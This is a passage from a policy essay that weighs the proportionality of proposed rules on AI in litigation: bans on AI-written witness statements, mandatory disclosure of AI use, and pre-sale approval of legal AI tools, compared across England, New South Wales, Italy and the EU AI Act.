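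Necessity is the harder step. A rule against letting AI change the substance of an account would protect the pedestrian's doubts about the van's speed and still let another witness tidy clumsy sentences. But that rule is vaguer, as shown by the doubts Law360 reported about the word "influence". Pinsent Masons' *Consultation opens over AI use in English litigation* quotes an expert who welcomed the earlier English proposals but wanted more precision. A witness needs no advice to follow a ban on using AI. For statements of fact, that clarity is a fair reason to choose a ban over the milder English rule.

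The ban does little harm to most witnesses, who can write their own account, but much more to someone who cannot organise a written account without help. The New South Wales practice note lets the court permit AI in an attachment to a statement in exceptional cases, but not in the statement itself. A ban limited to witness statements would pass the test if the court could make the same exception for the statement itself.

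A ban on AI covering all evidence would fail the necessity test, because it is enough for experts to disclose their use of AI, and business documents written before the dispute contain no witness's memory to protect.

New South Wales may find its ban hard to adjust because the current review may have to change the court rules as well as the practice note. By Lawyers, which publishes guides for law firms, reports that the state has also restricted AI in those rules, with a new rule on affidavits and changes to the code for expert witnesses.

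### Disclosure of every use of AI

Requiring lawyers to disclose AI use to the court is meant to keep documents accurate, but it does little to achieve this when most lawyers use AI. If 80 of every 100 skeleton arguments involved AI and two of those 80 cited an invented case, universal declarations would narrow the judge's search only from 100 documents to 80. Looking up the citations would find both invented cases, and the signer can do that before filing. A general declaration is therefore poorly suited to its purpose, and it is unnecessary because a duty to confirm citations achieves more. The Civil Justice Council rejected both such a declaration for lawyers' documents and a general duty on lawyers to name their tools.

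Ian Jeffery, the Law Society's chief executive, called for new rules on transparency alongside training and good governance, according to New Law Journal, while the Bar Council wanted no new rules for lawyers. The rules Jeffery wants need not require disclosure of every use of AI. Guidance from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary offers a middle course. Judges may at times ask individual lawyers to confirm that they have independently checked their AI research, so the burden falls on cases where something looks wrong.

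Disclosure to clients does better on suitability, because a client has no other way to learn which company receives their documents. But requiring a list of every tool, as Italy's law seems to do, goes further than necessary. A duty limited to tools that receive confidential documents or draft the advice would pass all four steps. The same reasoning supports disclosure by judges who use AI summaries before deciding.

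### Approval of legal AI tools before sale

None of the five sets of rules requires an outside body to approve the tools that lawyers buy. Even the AI Act will let companies assess their own court tools. But some lawyers want stricter checks, since most respondents to one Thomson Reuters survey supported certification.

The aim is legitimate because few lawyers can test a tool properly themselves. Approval suits it poorly, though, because it covers only the version the regulator tested, and suppliers change their models often. It would also miss general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which many lawyers use but which are not sold as legal tools. Extending approval to every chatbot that can answer a legal question would require legal regulators to license much of the AI industry.

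A milder rule would make suppliers publish their tools' error rates on a standard test, much as the AI Act will make suppliers of court tools state how accurate those tools are. Lawyers would then have most of the information they could get from approval, and they would still check the output.

The burden of approval would fall mostly on small suppliers. The SRA took eight months to examine Garfield. Even if a regulator needed only one month per update, a supplier that updated its product four times a year would spend a third of the year waiting. Large companies could cope with the delay more easily, and some lawyers might go back to unapproved chatbots.

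Approval is easier to justify for tools that draft judgments, because courts buy few of them and the parties cannot see the draft to correct it. An independent test before a court adopts such a tool would be a small burden compared with the harm from a fault repeated across thousands of cases. Examining the software of a firm like Garfield may also be justified if no lawyer will read each document before it goes out. These reasons do not apply to a research tool whose results a solicitor checks.

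### Which demands fit risk-based regulation

Risk-based regulation can include bans, and the AI Act itself bans nine practices. A rule conflicts with this approach when it imposes the same burden however little harm a use could do. For example, it might require the same disclosure to clients for a spelling checker as for a tool that drafts their legal advice, or the same approval for a case-law search engine as for a system that drafts judgments. The narrower versions of all three demands avoid this because each targets a harm that ordinary checks would probably miss.

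Whether a framework can include the narrower versions also depends on whom it regulates. The AI Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, but a witness who uses AI to rewrite a statement will usually use a general chatbot. A rule on witness statements therefore fits poorly in the Act and has to come from national rules of procedure. Stricter treatment of lawyers' tools would fit more easily. The Commission may add a use to Annex III if it falls within a listed area, such as the administration of justice, and is at least as risky as the uses already there. But the company would then assess its own tool, without outside approval. A member state that required outside approval on its own would probably conflict with the Act, which generally stops countries from adding restrictions on AI.

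England has the opposite difficulty. Its courts and regulators could easily require a declaration from witnesses, or require lawyers to tell clients which tools receive their documents, because they already have authority over both groups. But the SRA has no power over a software company that is not a law firm, so requiring approval before sale would need an Act of Parliament. English courts can still refuse to buy a tool that has not passed an independent test, and the judiciary's steering group can already insist on such a test.

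One advantage of uniform rules over risk-based ones is that people can follow them without judging the risk. A litigant in person may not know that a chatbot's case citations are riskier than its grammar. The duty to confirm citations is uniform in this way, and it takes little enough effort to be proportionate even for people who never use AI.
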